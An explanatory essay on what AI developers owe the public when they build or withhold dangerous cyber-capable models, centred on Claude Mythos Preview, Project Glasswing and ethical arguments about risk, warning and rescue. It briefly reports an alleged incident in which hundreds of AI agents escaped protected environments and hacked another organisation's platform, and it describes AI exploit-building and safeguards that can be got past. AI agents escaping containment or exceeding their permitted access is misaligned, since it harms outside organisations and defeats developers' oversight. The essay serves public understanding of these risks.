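# What AI developers owe the public when they build and withhold dangerous capabilities

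## Dangerous capabilities and the ways of withholding them

Withholding is a developer's decision not to give the public access to a finished AI model or to some of its abilities. AI companies earn much of their money by selling access to their models, so they have a strong reason to release each one as soon as it is ready. In 2026, however, leading developers kept some of their most capable models internal or gave access only to selected organisations, because they feared what would happen if everyone could use them.

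When a developer withholds a dangerous model, the decision affects people outside the company who had no part in it. A hospital may run software with a flaw that the developer's model has already found. A security firm without the model may have to compete with one that has it. Outsiders who hear that a model is dangerous have few ways to check. People disagree about what the developer owes those affected, and their arguments draw on both ethics and decades of practice in computer security. Most of the evidence concerns cybersecurity, where developers have gone furthest in withholding capabilities, but similar questions arise for models with advanced knowledge of biology.

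### Flaws, exploits and patches

A dual-use capability can be used for both protection and attack. Suppose a model can find a mistake in a web browser's code that would let a malicious web page take over a visitor's computer. The browser's maker can use the finding to fix the mistake, and a criminal can use it to write the malicious page. A developer that wants to sell only the protective use has to tell apart either the two customers or their requests, which may look identical.

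A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner never meant to allow. An exploit is a working method, usually a piece of code, for taking advantage of a vulnerability. The research organisation Epoch AI points out in its review of the evidence on AI hacking that finding a vulnerability and building an exploit are separate skills, and that an attacker needs both. A patch is the corrected code that the software's maker sends out. It protects only the people who install it, and attackers can still exploit the flaw against everyone else. New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, warns that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, which leaves organisations less time to patch.

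A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw for which no fix exists when attackers learn of it or first use it. Attackers prize these flaws because even careful defenders have no patch to install. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC cyber warning over zero-day vulnerabilities*, most of the 15 flaws that attackers routinely exploited in 2023 began as zero-days. AI developers tend to use the term more loosely. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, applies it to any flaw that the software's developers did not know about, so its counts may include many flaws that no attacker has ever noticed.

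An Anthropic experiment, reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), shows that a model can be much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. The researchers started with vulnerabilities that the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, all of which Mozilla had fixed in Firefox 148. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the test with Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, it produced working exploits 181 times. The experiment did not test the models' ability to find the flaws, and it targeted only one component of an outdated browser, but these limits do not easily explain the size of the increase.

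The same researchers had not set out to train a model to hack. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, and they say the same improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. If they are right, a developer cannot simply leave out the hacking ability when it trains a model to program better.

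A developer can add safeguards, measures that prevent or limit misuse of a model. A common one is a classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Since an honest security engineer and a criminal may ask for the same thing, a strict classifier will also block legitimate work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on the company's public models as conservative enough to block most cyber work, and acknowledges that they sometimes interfere with ordinary secure programming.

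### From not building to open weights

A developer that expects a model to be dangerous has a range of choices, from never building it to giving it away. These choices differ in who can use the model, who can monitor that use, and whether the developer can later withdraw it.

| Choice | Who can use the model | Who can monitor its use | Can the developer recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not building | Nobody | There is no use to monitor | There is nothing to recall |
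| Internal deployment only | The developer's staff | The developer, plus any outsiders it invites in | Yes |
| Restricted access | Vetted people or organisations | The developer | Yes, by ending their access |
| Public service with safeguards | Any customer, within the limits that the safeguards set | The developer | Yes, by closing the service |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads it | Nobody, once people run it on their own machines | No |

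Not building a model is the only way to eliminate the danger it would pose, but this also gives up the model's uses in defence and does nothing about what rivals build. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that some insiders still want their companies to stop training new models entirely.

Internal deployment means that a developer uses a model for its own work, whether or not it releases the model. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Customers and criminals cannot reach a model kept internal, but staff can, and the model may behave in ways they did not intend.

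Restricted access and a public service use much the same technical setup. The model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and customers send it requests over the internet and receive answers. The model's parameters, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, stay on those computers. The developer can therefore keep records and cut off a customer who breaks the rules. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for the company's most capable public model in technical fields, users must by default accept that Anthropic retains their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. A model can also be withdrawn after release. An earlier version, Fable 5, went offline after a US government order in June 2026, and Anthropic later restored it.

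An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Users can retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse, and the developer can neither see what they do with it nor withdraw the copies they have downloaded. Theft can have a similar effect, since someone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the developer's controls. Every option between not building a model and releasing its weights therefore depends on the developer's security.

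Developers can also change what they withhold, and from whom, over time. In a staged release, a developer offers a model to wider groups or with more capability at each step. One purpose of the early steps is to give chosen defenders a head start, a period when they have a model that attackers and the public do not yet have. Defenders here include anyone who protects systems or people from attack, such as a large software company, a hospital's IT staff or an unpaid volunteer who maintains a widely used program.

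### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The episode that made these choices a public issue began in March 2026, when the magazine Fortune reported on a draft blog post that Anthropic had made public by accident. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that the draft described a model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", and that shares in several security companies fell by 5% to 11% after the news. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available, and launched a restricted-access programme called Project Glasswing.

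Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the company's reasons. AI models had become better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Other developers would soon have models with similar abilities, and some might not be careful about who used them. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to develop them first on a less risky model. Meanwhile, maintainers of the most important software could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their code. A later paper, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), says the company was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of exploits and combine these into complete attacks.

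The announcement named twelve launch partners, including Anthropic. The other eleven were mostly large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chip and network equipment makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The remaining two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million for the security of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Of this, $2.5 million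 went through the Linux Foundation to two projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

Anthropic said it had already used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which much other software uses to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

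Outsiders could check little of this at first, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Carlini and colleagues would not describe those. The programmer Simon Willison checked one flaw in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026). He found the OpenBSD patch, dated 25 March, and confirmed that the code around it was about 27 years old. He remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz", but he thought Anthropic's caution was warranted in this case, partly because maintainers of well-known open-source programs said they were already receiving a flood of good AI-written bug reports.

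The UK government's AI Security Institute provided better evidence in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. It estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

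These results may overstate or understate the model's abilities. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which someone had already given it access. It also failed a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems. But its performance was still rising when it reached the testers' computing limit. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported in mid-May that a newer version had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. A developer that withholds a model based on one set of tests may have to reassess it within weeks.

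### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released a comparable model to the general public soon afterwards. On 9 June 2026, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it announced two products built on one underlying model. Fable 5 was for everyone and had safeguards that passed some requests to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 was for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, with some of those safeguards lifted. In *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Axios points out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a model of this class. Anthropic said that the new safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions on average.

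The arrangement still holds in December 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes the current pair as the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to all users, with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Under Anthropic's current terms, individual security researchers can also apply for the lowest of its three tiers of access.

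For most customers, the difference between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 is small. Anthropic gives them scores of 74.6% and 75.3%, respectively, on a test of scientific research tasks. A professional security tester would notice the difference immediately, since Fable passes many security-testing requests to a weaker model. Anthropic now withholds certain abilities of a model that millions of people could in principle use, whereas in April it withheld the whole model. This spreads the benefits much more widely, but it also relies heavily on the safeguards, because anyone who got past them would have some of the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users.

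According to Mills, whose November 2026 report draws on more than two dozen sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell.

### Four separate questions

The Mythos Preview affair involved at least four decisions, and a person can approve of one while objecting to another. Arguments about it often treat them as a single decision that was either responsible or not.

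Whether to withhold a model depends on how much harm its release would add and how much good the delay would prevent. What to disclose is a separate decision, because a company that withholds a model can hide its existence or describe it at length. Anthropic did the latter in April, when it published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company had never before published a model card for a model it was not selling.

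A developer has to decide whom to admit only if it chooses restricted access, and a sound reason for keeping a model from the public does not determine which defenders should have it. Willison was content to wait for access, but a company that runs a power grid might not be.

Anthropic chose its partners itself, although it was also discussing the model's capabilities with US officials. In the same announcement, it suggested that an independent body with members from industry and government might eventually be a better place for large security projects of this sort.

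## Why a developer might owe the public anything

A company that pays to use a model has a contract, which settles most of what the AI developer owes it. A hospital that runs flawed software may have no dealings with the AI developer. If the AI developer owes the hospital a warning or a repair, that obligation must come from something other than a contract.

Philosophers and judges have proposed several reasons why people owe things to strangers, and five are relevant to dangerous models. A developer exposes outsiders to risk, knows about dangers that they do not, and may be able to help them with little effort. Outsiders also depend on the developer's choices, and it has made public promises. These reasons support different duties, so a developer might owe people a warning without owing them the use of its model.

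A simple case makes the differences easier to see. A locksmith works out how to make a key that opens every door in his town, makes one, and puts it in his safe. Nobody else knows how to make one, and he has time to re-cut every lock so that the key no longer fits. He has long promised, on a notice in his window, to tell the town about any weakness he finds in its locks. Most householders have never bought anything from him. The key stands for a dangerous model, and re-cutting a lock stands for patching a program.

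### Exposing others to risk

A developer that builds a dangerous model makes the public less safe, even if it never releases the model. Thieves may copy the parameters, the model may do damage while the developer uses it internally, and rivals who hear what it can do learn what they could build.

Accidents may already have happened. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), several nonprofits allege that hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked into another organisation's online platform. They also allege that OpenAI took days to find out.

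In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson asks when people may impose risks on others. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless something overrides it, and considers several rules for what could override it. One rule, which professional risk analysts usually follow, would allow any risk whose total benefits outweigh it, but this lets one person profit by endangering another. A rule requiring that the benefits to the person at risk outweigh the risk to her would be too strict. It would stop all car traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from most of the drivers who endanger her.

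Hansson then allows people to impose the same risk on each other for mutual benefit. This permits driving, but it does not cover someone who lives near one factory and uses only the products of another. He therefore widens the rule to include any social system of risk-taking that works to each person's advantage. Even that would permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be alone, while another class lives in safety and takes most of the gains. His final proposal, which he calls preliminary, adds that the system must be equitable. Applied to a developer, the argument runs:

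1. Nobody may expose others to a risk unless it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to their advantage.
2. A developer that builds a dangerous model exposes outsiders to risks from theft, accident and imitation, whether or not it releases the model.
3. The developer must therefore see that outsiders get a fair share of the benefits, or else not create the risk.

A right against risk seems to forbid almost everything. Hansson agrees that a strict version would make society impossible, since anyone who drives in a town slightly raises the residents' chances of dying. It is also hard to set a probability below which the right no longer applies. Robert Nozick, whom Hansson cites, pointed out that a tradition that treats stealing even a penny as a violation of rights has no principled way to choose such a threshold. A developer could add that its model barely increases the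 danger to any one hospital, and that the patches it makes possible more than offset the increase.

Hansson argues that an equitable system overrides the right not to be exposed to risk but does not cancel it. The developer must still justify the risk to the hospital that bears it, and a larger benefit to society as a whole is not enough. If the right keeps some of its force, the developer plausibly also owes precautions beforehand and compensation if things go wrong. The developer's own low estimate of the risk does not settle the matter, because, as Hansson observes, the possibility that the experts are mistaken may be a dominant part of the risk for non-experts.

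The argument is least certain when applied to imitation. Hansson leaves open whether a person who risks an outcome must raise its probability or contribute to causing it. A developer whose stolen model ends up with criminals has plainly contributed to the harm, but it is much less clear that a developer is responsible for a rival that independently builds the same thing.

### Knowing about a danger

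Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff on 27 October 1969. According to her parents, he had told a psychologist at a University of California hospital two months earlier that he intended to do so. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, and they did, but soon let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tatiana or her family. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California ruled that the parents could sue the therapists for failing to protect her. It did not decide whether the therapists had been negligent.

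The common law does not generally require people to warn others about the danger a third person poses. The court relied on an exception for those who have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the potential victim, and it held that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient. It acknowledged that therapists often predict violence wrongly, but it thought the lives saved by some warnings justified the unnecessary ones. It also held that patients' confidentiality must give way when the public is in danger.

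The argument applies to developers if two premises hold. The first is that people who know of a serious danger, and have a special relationship with its source, must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victims. The second is that a developer knows more than outsiders about what its model can do and controls the model more closely than a therapist controls a patient. If both hold, the developer owes potential victims reasonable care, which will often include a warning. This moral reasoning does not depend on the profession, but the ruling concerned therapists, so it does not create a settled legal duty for developers.

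The same court set a limit four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a juvenile offender into his mother's custody although he had threatened to kill a young child in the neighbourhood, without saying which one. Within 24 hours he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away. The majority held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because the boy belonged to a "large amorphous public group of potential targets". It feared that agencies would have to issue too many general warnings for people to keep paying attention, and doubted that warnings would add much to precautions people already took, such as locking their doors.

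Justice Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, disagreed with this limit in his *Thompson* dissent. He argued that the victim's identity affects what reasonable care requires, but does not determine whether anyone owes it. The county could at least have told the mother, who might then have watched her son more closely. His argument suggests that a developer might still have a duty to warn about a model that can attack widely used software, even though the model threatens almost everybody.

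Even the majority's reasoning could support a duty to warn software makers. The majority accepted that a releasing agency may be liable for failing to warn a "readily identifiable" group that a warning could effectively reach. When a model finds a flaw in a program, the developer can usually identify the program's maintainer, who can act on a warning. A public announcement that a dangerous model exists is much more like the general warnings the majority thought useless, although it may persuade some defenders to patch sooner.

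The majority also distinguished an earlier case, *Johnson v. State of California* (1968). The state had placed a violent youth in a foster home without telling the foster mother about his history, and he attacked her. The state owed her a warning because it had created a danger that she could not readily discover. This reasoning applies more to a developer that builds a hacking model than to a researcher who finds a flaw.

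### Helping at little cost

Peter Singer argues in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that if he walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it, he ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though his clothes will get muddy. He explains this with a principle: if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. He also defends a more demanding version, which requires us to act unless we would have to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance.

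Singer's milder principle implies that a developer ought to use its model to find and report flaws when this would prevent serious break-ins without a morally significant sacrifice. A developer can do this at least some of the time. The argument does not depend on how the danger arose, and it applies to distant strangers. Singer denies that distance matters in itself, although it may affect how well we can judge what people need.

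But the principle can demand a great deal. Singer accepts that, given the suffering in the world, it would require people to work full time to relieve it. A developer might have to provide free security work to every organisation with old software. The developer might also ask why the duty should fall on AI companies rather than on any other company with money to spare.

Singer does not think that an unwelcome conclusion refutes his principle, but a developer can accept the milder version without accepting a duty to do unlimited work. That version does not require morally significant sacrifices, such as lending the model so widely that thieves could easily copy it. The developer resembles the only person at the pond who can swim, because many other companies could pay for security work but few could find the same flaws.

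Singer says that a bystander does not owe less because others are doing nothing. But if others have already helped, there is less left to do. A developer could reasonably do less for hospitals if a competitor had already repaired the hospitals' software, but not merely because the competitor was able to.

### Depending on someone's choices

Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) offers another explanation of why some people owe us more than others do. Goodin argues that doctors and parents have special duties because patients and children are vulnerable to what they do, not because doctors and parents have accepted those duties. If he is right, strangers who are equally vulnerable to someone's choices can have a similar claim, even if that person never agreed to protect them.

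Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes what people have at stake when AI becomes better at finding software flaws. Software protects their private messages, health records, financial data and location histories, and they often have little choice about which organisations hold these. They cannot patch a hospital's computers themselves. While one developer has the only model that can find certain flaws, people's safety depends partly on whether that developer reports the flaws, keeps the model secure and chooses its customers carefully. On Goodin's view, this dependence gives the developer a special responsibility towards them. The responsibility lasts as long as they depend on the developer, whereas the duty of Singer's passer-by ends once the child is safe.

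But people depend on many others too. A patient's records may be exposed because the hospital was slow to patch, the software maker was careless or the government failed to catch a criminal, so singling out the AI developer may seem arbitrary. Privacy International itself thinks open-weight models can probably already replicate the results that made Mythos notable, although it bases this on a general comparison of open and closed models and did not repeat the same tests. If it is right, people depend less on Anthropic's decisions than they would if Mythos were unique.

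These points limit the developer's responsibility without removing it. Several parties can be responsible for the same patient, each according to what it can do. The hospital should install patches, and the software maker should write them. The developer is most responsible for flaws that only it knows about, because nobody else can start the repair.

### Making promises

Developers also bind themselves by making public commitments. OpenAI stated in its 2018 charter that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. Anthropic made a much narrower promise, to report on Project Glasswing within 90 days. The argument is that those who invite others to rely on a commitment ought to keep it, and that developers, having invited the public to rely on theirs, owe the public what they promised.

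People might rely on what a developer says about its own work, as a recent case shows. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In response, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards in place (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). A state official deciding how hard to press for outside oversight could reasonably take that statement into account.

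Corporate promises, however, are a weak basis for a duty to the public. The company writes them, can revise them, and usually decides for itself whether it has kept them. They can also be vague. OpenAI's spokesperson did not specify in the published statement which safeguards would be enough, and a duty to humanity is too broad to determine what a company should do on a given day. Worse, a developer that promised nothing would owe nothing on this ground, which seems to reward developers for not making promises.

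The last problem is less serious than it looks, because the other four grounds apply to silent companies too. A promise can add precision. It is hard to derive a 90-day deadline from Singer's pond example, but once a company has announced one, people can easily see if it misses it. A company may sometimes have good reason to change its policy. But if the old policy earned it trust or helped it avoid stricter rules, the company should give notice and explain the change, and not drop the commitment just when it becomes burdensome.

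### Changing the locksmith's case

All five grounds apply to the locksmith as first described. He has to keep the key secure, re-cut locks where he can and tell people who can act on the information. He also has to warn them carefully, since a public announcement that a master key is possible would also reach burglars and rival locksmiths.

Suppose instead that he found the key in the street. He did not create the danger, so he owes no compensation for the key's existence, and the reasoning in *Johnson* no longer supports a duty to warn. His position is similar to that of the campus police in *Tarasoff*. They had dealt with Poddar directly, but the court found that they had no special relationship with him or Tatiana, and so no duty to warn her. Taking the key home changes this somewhat, because he now controls it and would expose his neighbours to a new risk if he stored it carelessly.

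The arguments from rescue, vulnerability and promises do not depend on who created the danger. A passer-by should help a drowning child no matter who pushed her in, and the promise in the locksmith's window covers any weakness he finds. A developer can be both maker and finder. Anthropic built the model that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, though it did not write the flaw itself.

Now suppose the locksmith made the key and a rival will have one in six months. He should still keep his own key away from burglars, because six months without break-ins is worth having. Secrecy alone will not protect anyone after that, so warnings and repairs become more urgent. The householders will also depend less on him once the rival can do the same damage or the same repairs. He is still bound by his promise and still responsible for any harm his own key does in the meantime. Anthropic made a similar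 forecast about its rivals when it launched Project Glasswing.

If the locksmith can re-cut only fifty locks, he has no duty to re-cut the rest. He must still use those fifty repairs well, and he may owe the other householders whatever else is within his power, such as advice to fit a bolt or instructions for other locksmiths. He must also make sure the repairs do not make matters worse. If burglars can learn how the key works by comparing a new lock with an old one, people with old locks face a greater danger. Hansson's demand for an equitable system matters most here, because some people would bear a larger risk while others got the protection. Anthropic faced a version of this problem when it started Project Glasswing with just over fifty organisations. Choosing which defenders to help also raises questions of fairness.

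### Property and rivals

A developer may own its model in much the same way that the locksmith owns his key. Owners are normally entitled to refuse others the use of their property, but not to endanger the neighbours with it, so a person who owns explosives may not keep them however he likes. Singer goes further, quoting Thomas Aquinas's view that the division of property must not stop people from meeting their needs with material goods. He considers preventing mass starvation at least as pressing as upholding property norms.

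Most of the proposed duties leave ownership intact, whether or not Aquinas is right. For example, a developer can report a flaw without giving away its model. The property objection is therefore strongest against a general right of access. Only an unusual case would override that objection, such as one where a defender faces grave danger and cannot get adequate help any other way.

A developer may also argue that someone else would have built the model. If a rival would have had the same model within weeks, the developer has added less to the total danger, so its restraint could achieve less and it may owe less in compensation. But it is still answerable for harm that its own copy causes, and it has at least as much reason to warn people, since they will soon face the same danger from other developers' models.

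The argument fails as a complete excuse for much the same reason that a bystander at the pond cannot blame the other bystanders. If it worked, each developer could point to the others, and nobody would answer for a danger they had created together. The argument may also be false, since a developer that shows what is possible can lead its rivals to build similar models sooner. In November 2026, four nonprofits made the related complaint, quoted in ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

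### The case for not building

On 12 November four nonprofits, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They think the companies should not be building models with dangerous capabilities at all, and they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies have created a public nuisance, which is a harm to public health or to people's use of their property.

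Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits consider unlawful. Two are making AI systems that improve themselves and building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack into other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling in the case by 13 November.

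Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow nonprofit plaintiffs rely heavily on what the companies' leaders have said. They quote Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". They also quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Elon Musk, who compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". In addition, they cite a Google DeepMind paper on the possibility that AI as capable as humans could arrive by 2030 and do harm that would "permanently destroy humanity".

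These statements are good evidence that the leaders knew about serious dangers, which affects whether they should have warned people or taken more care. They are weaker evidence of how likely the dangers are. Altman's remark is more than ten years old, and Amodei, as ABC News notes, also gave a three in four chance that things would go well. Most of the warnings concern future systems that could escape human control, while Mythos Preview raised more immediate fears that criminals would get a better tool.

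The householders could still fairly ask the locksmith why he made the key. Under Hansson's rule, he should not have made it if he could neither contain the danger nor give the town a fair share of the benefits. Compensation might not cover the harm afterwards. The nonprofits cite a stock-market filing in which Anthropic stated that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company has a stronger reason to avoid risking damage if it could never pay for it.

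A duty not to build would still leave the other duties in place. Melting down the key does not repair any locks, and a locksmith who was wrong to make it owes the town more as a result. One company would also struggle to achieve much by stopping alone. The nonprofits partly addressed this by suing five developers together, but a ruling against those five would not bind developers abroad. The argument is therefore strongest before a developer trains a model whose dangers it does not know how to contain. It is less useful for deciding what to do with a model that already exists.

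Besides a lawsuit for continuing to build, developers face one for allegedly agreeing to hold back. Tanaka (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact*, reported in September that four subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI progress at the expense of paying customers.

### What each ground supports

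The five grounds differ least on warning and most on access. In the table, restraint includes keeping a model secure, limiting who can use it and, in some cases, not building it. Help means finding or repairing flaws for someone else, and access means letting outsiders use the model themselves.

| Ground | Warning | Restraint | Help | Access | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposing risk | Yes, so that people can protect themselves | Yes, unless the system of risk-taking is equitable and benefits those at risk | Yes, to reduce the danger the developer created | Only if a fair share of the benefits requires it | Yes, for harm the developer caused |
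| Knowledge of a danger | Yes, above all to identifiable people who can act on it | Sometimes, as part of reasonable care | Sometimes, if a warning is not enough | No | Yes, if a careless failure to warn led to harm |
| Rescue | Yes, when it costs little | Yes, when it costs little | Yes, up to a morally significant sacrifice | Only if safer forms of help would fail | No |
| Vulnerability | Yes, to those who depend on the developer | Yes, while they depend on it | Yes, in proportion to its power over the outcome | Sometimes, if defenders cannot protect people without it | Weak support |
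| Promises | If promised | If promised | If promised | If promised | Possibly, for losses from relying on a broken promise |

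## When withholding a model is justified

Keeping a dangerous model from criminals also keeps it from hospitals, small security firms and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. A developer that withholds a model for the public's sake needs some reason to think the public will be safer as a result. The usual argument has four premises:

1. Releasing the model would add to what attackers can do.
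2. Withholding it would delay those attackers.
3. The harm avoided would exceed the benefit lost.
4. The developer could not undo a release.

If all four conditions hold, the developer should withhold the model for as long as they continue to hold. The first three would be enough if the developer could be certain of them. The fourth, irreversibility, matters because developers are usually guessing, and a developer can later release a model it wrongly withheld but cannot take back weights it has published. The case for withholding is therefore stronger for open weights than for a public service that the developer runs and monitors.

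### What a release would add

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The design of the hydrogen bomb is a plausible example. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that probably only four governments knew the design until the late 1970s, when staff at the Progressive magazine pieced it together and published it. The staff accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb, but thought nuclear secrecy was doing more damage.

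A model's weights are information, and so is a description of how the model found a flaw. A developer that withholds a model can therefore still create an information hazard through what it publishes about the model.

Releasing hazardous information may add little harm, since attackers may already have it or something just as good. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues applied this idea to open-weight models in 2024. They argued that the risk of an open model must be measured against its substitutes, according to the summary in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). Suppose criminals can already find 90 flaws in a program with models they have downloaded, and a new model would find the same 90 and five more. The new model's marginal risk comes from the five extra flaws, plus any time and money it saves criminals in finding the other 90.

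In July 2026 the marginal risk of releasing the best closed models was probably large. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared these models with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They gave each model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. With their safeguards off, the most capable closed models exploited an average of 20 flaws in ways that would let an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 did this with none of the flaws, though it did better than the previous open-weight leader.

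Whether withholding a model is justified can change within weeks. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model could work backwards from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. With $1,000 of computing, it built an attack that could read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who loaded a web page. A closed model with the same ability is still dangerous, but releasing it would now add less danger than before.

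Deciding what to release by marginal risk, the risk each model adds over the previous one, can let small increases accumulate into a large one. Ten developers could each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last and correctly report that it added very little risk, even though the tenth model was highly dangerous and available to everyone.

### One developer among several

Withholding delays attackers only until someone else supplies a comparable model, and Bostrom and his co-authors show how this can happen even if every developer means well. Suppose that several developers could each release a dangerous model, that release would do more harm than good, and that each judges the matter independently. The model gets out if just one of them wrongly decides that it is safe. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If N developers each have a probability p of making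 the mistake, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If five developers each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is 41%. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%.

One developer's restraint may achieve little in these conditions. If one of the five resolves never to release, the chance that any of them will falls by only seven percentage points, to 34%. Its restraint may also delay the release if the others would have released later.

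When each developer decides alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. A group can avoid this by deciding together. If the five developers held a vote and all respected the result, at least three would have to be wrong for the model to be released, and the chance of that is under 1%. American microbiologists set a precedent in 1974, when they agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February.

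Developers that cannot consult each other can still correct for the unilateralist's curse. Before releasing a model, a developer should suppose that every other developer in the same position has decided against release, and ask how likely its own judgment is to be right in that case.

The 41% figure depends on the errors being independent, but AI developers read much of the same research and run many of the same tests. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful release would be 10%, and a vote would not reduce it. However, the formula leaves out commercial pressure, which could make each developer more likely to persuade itself that release is safe.

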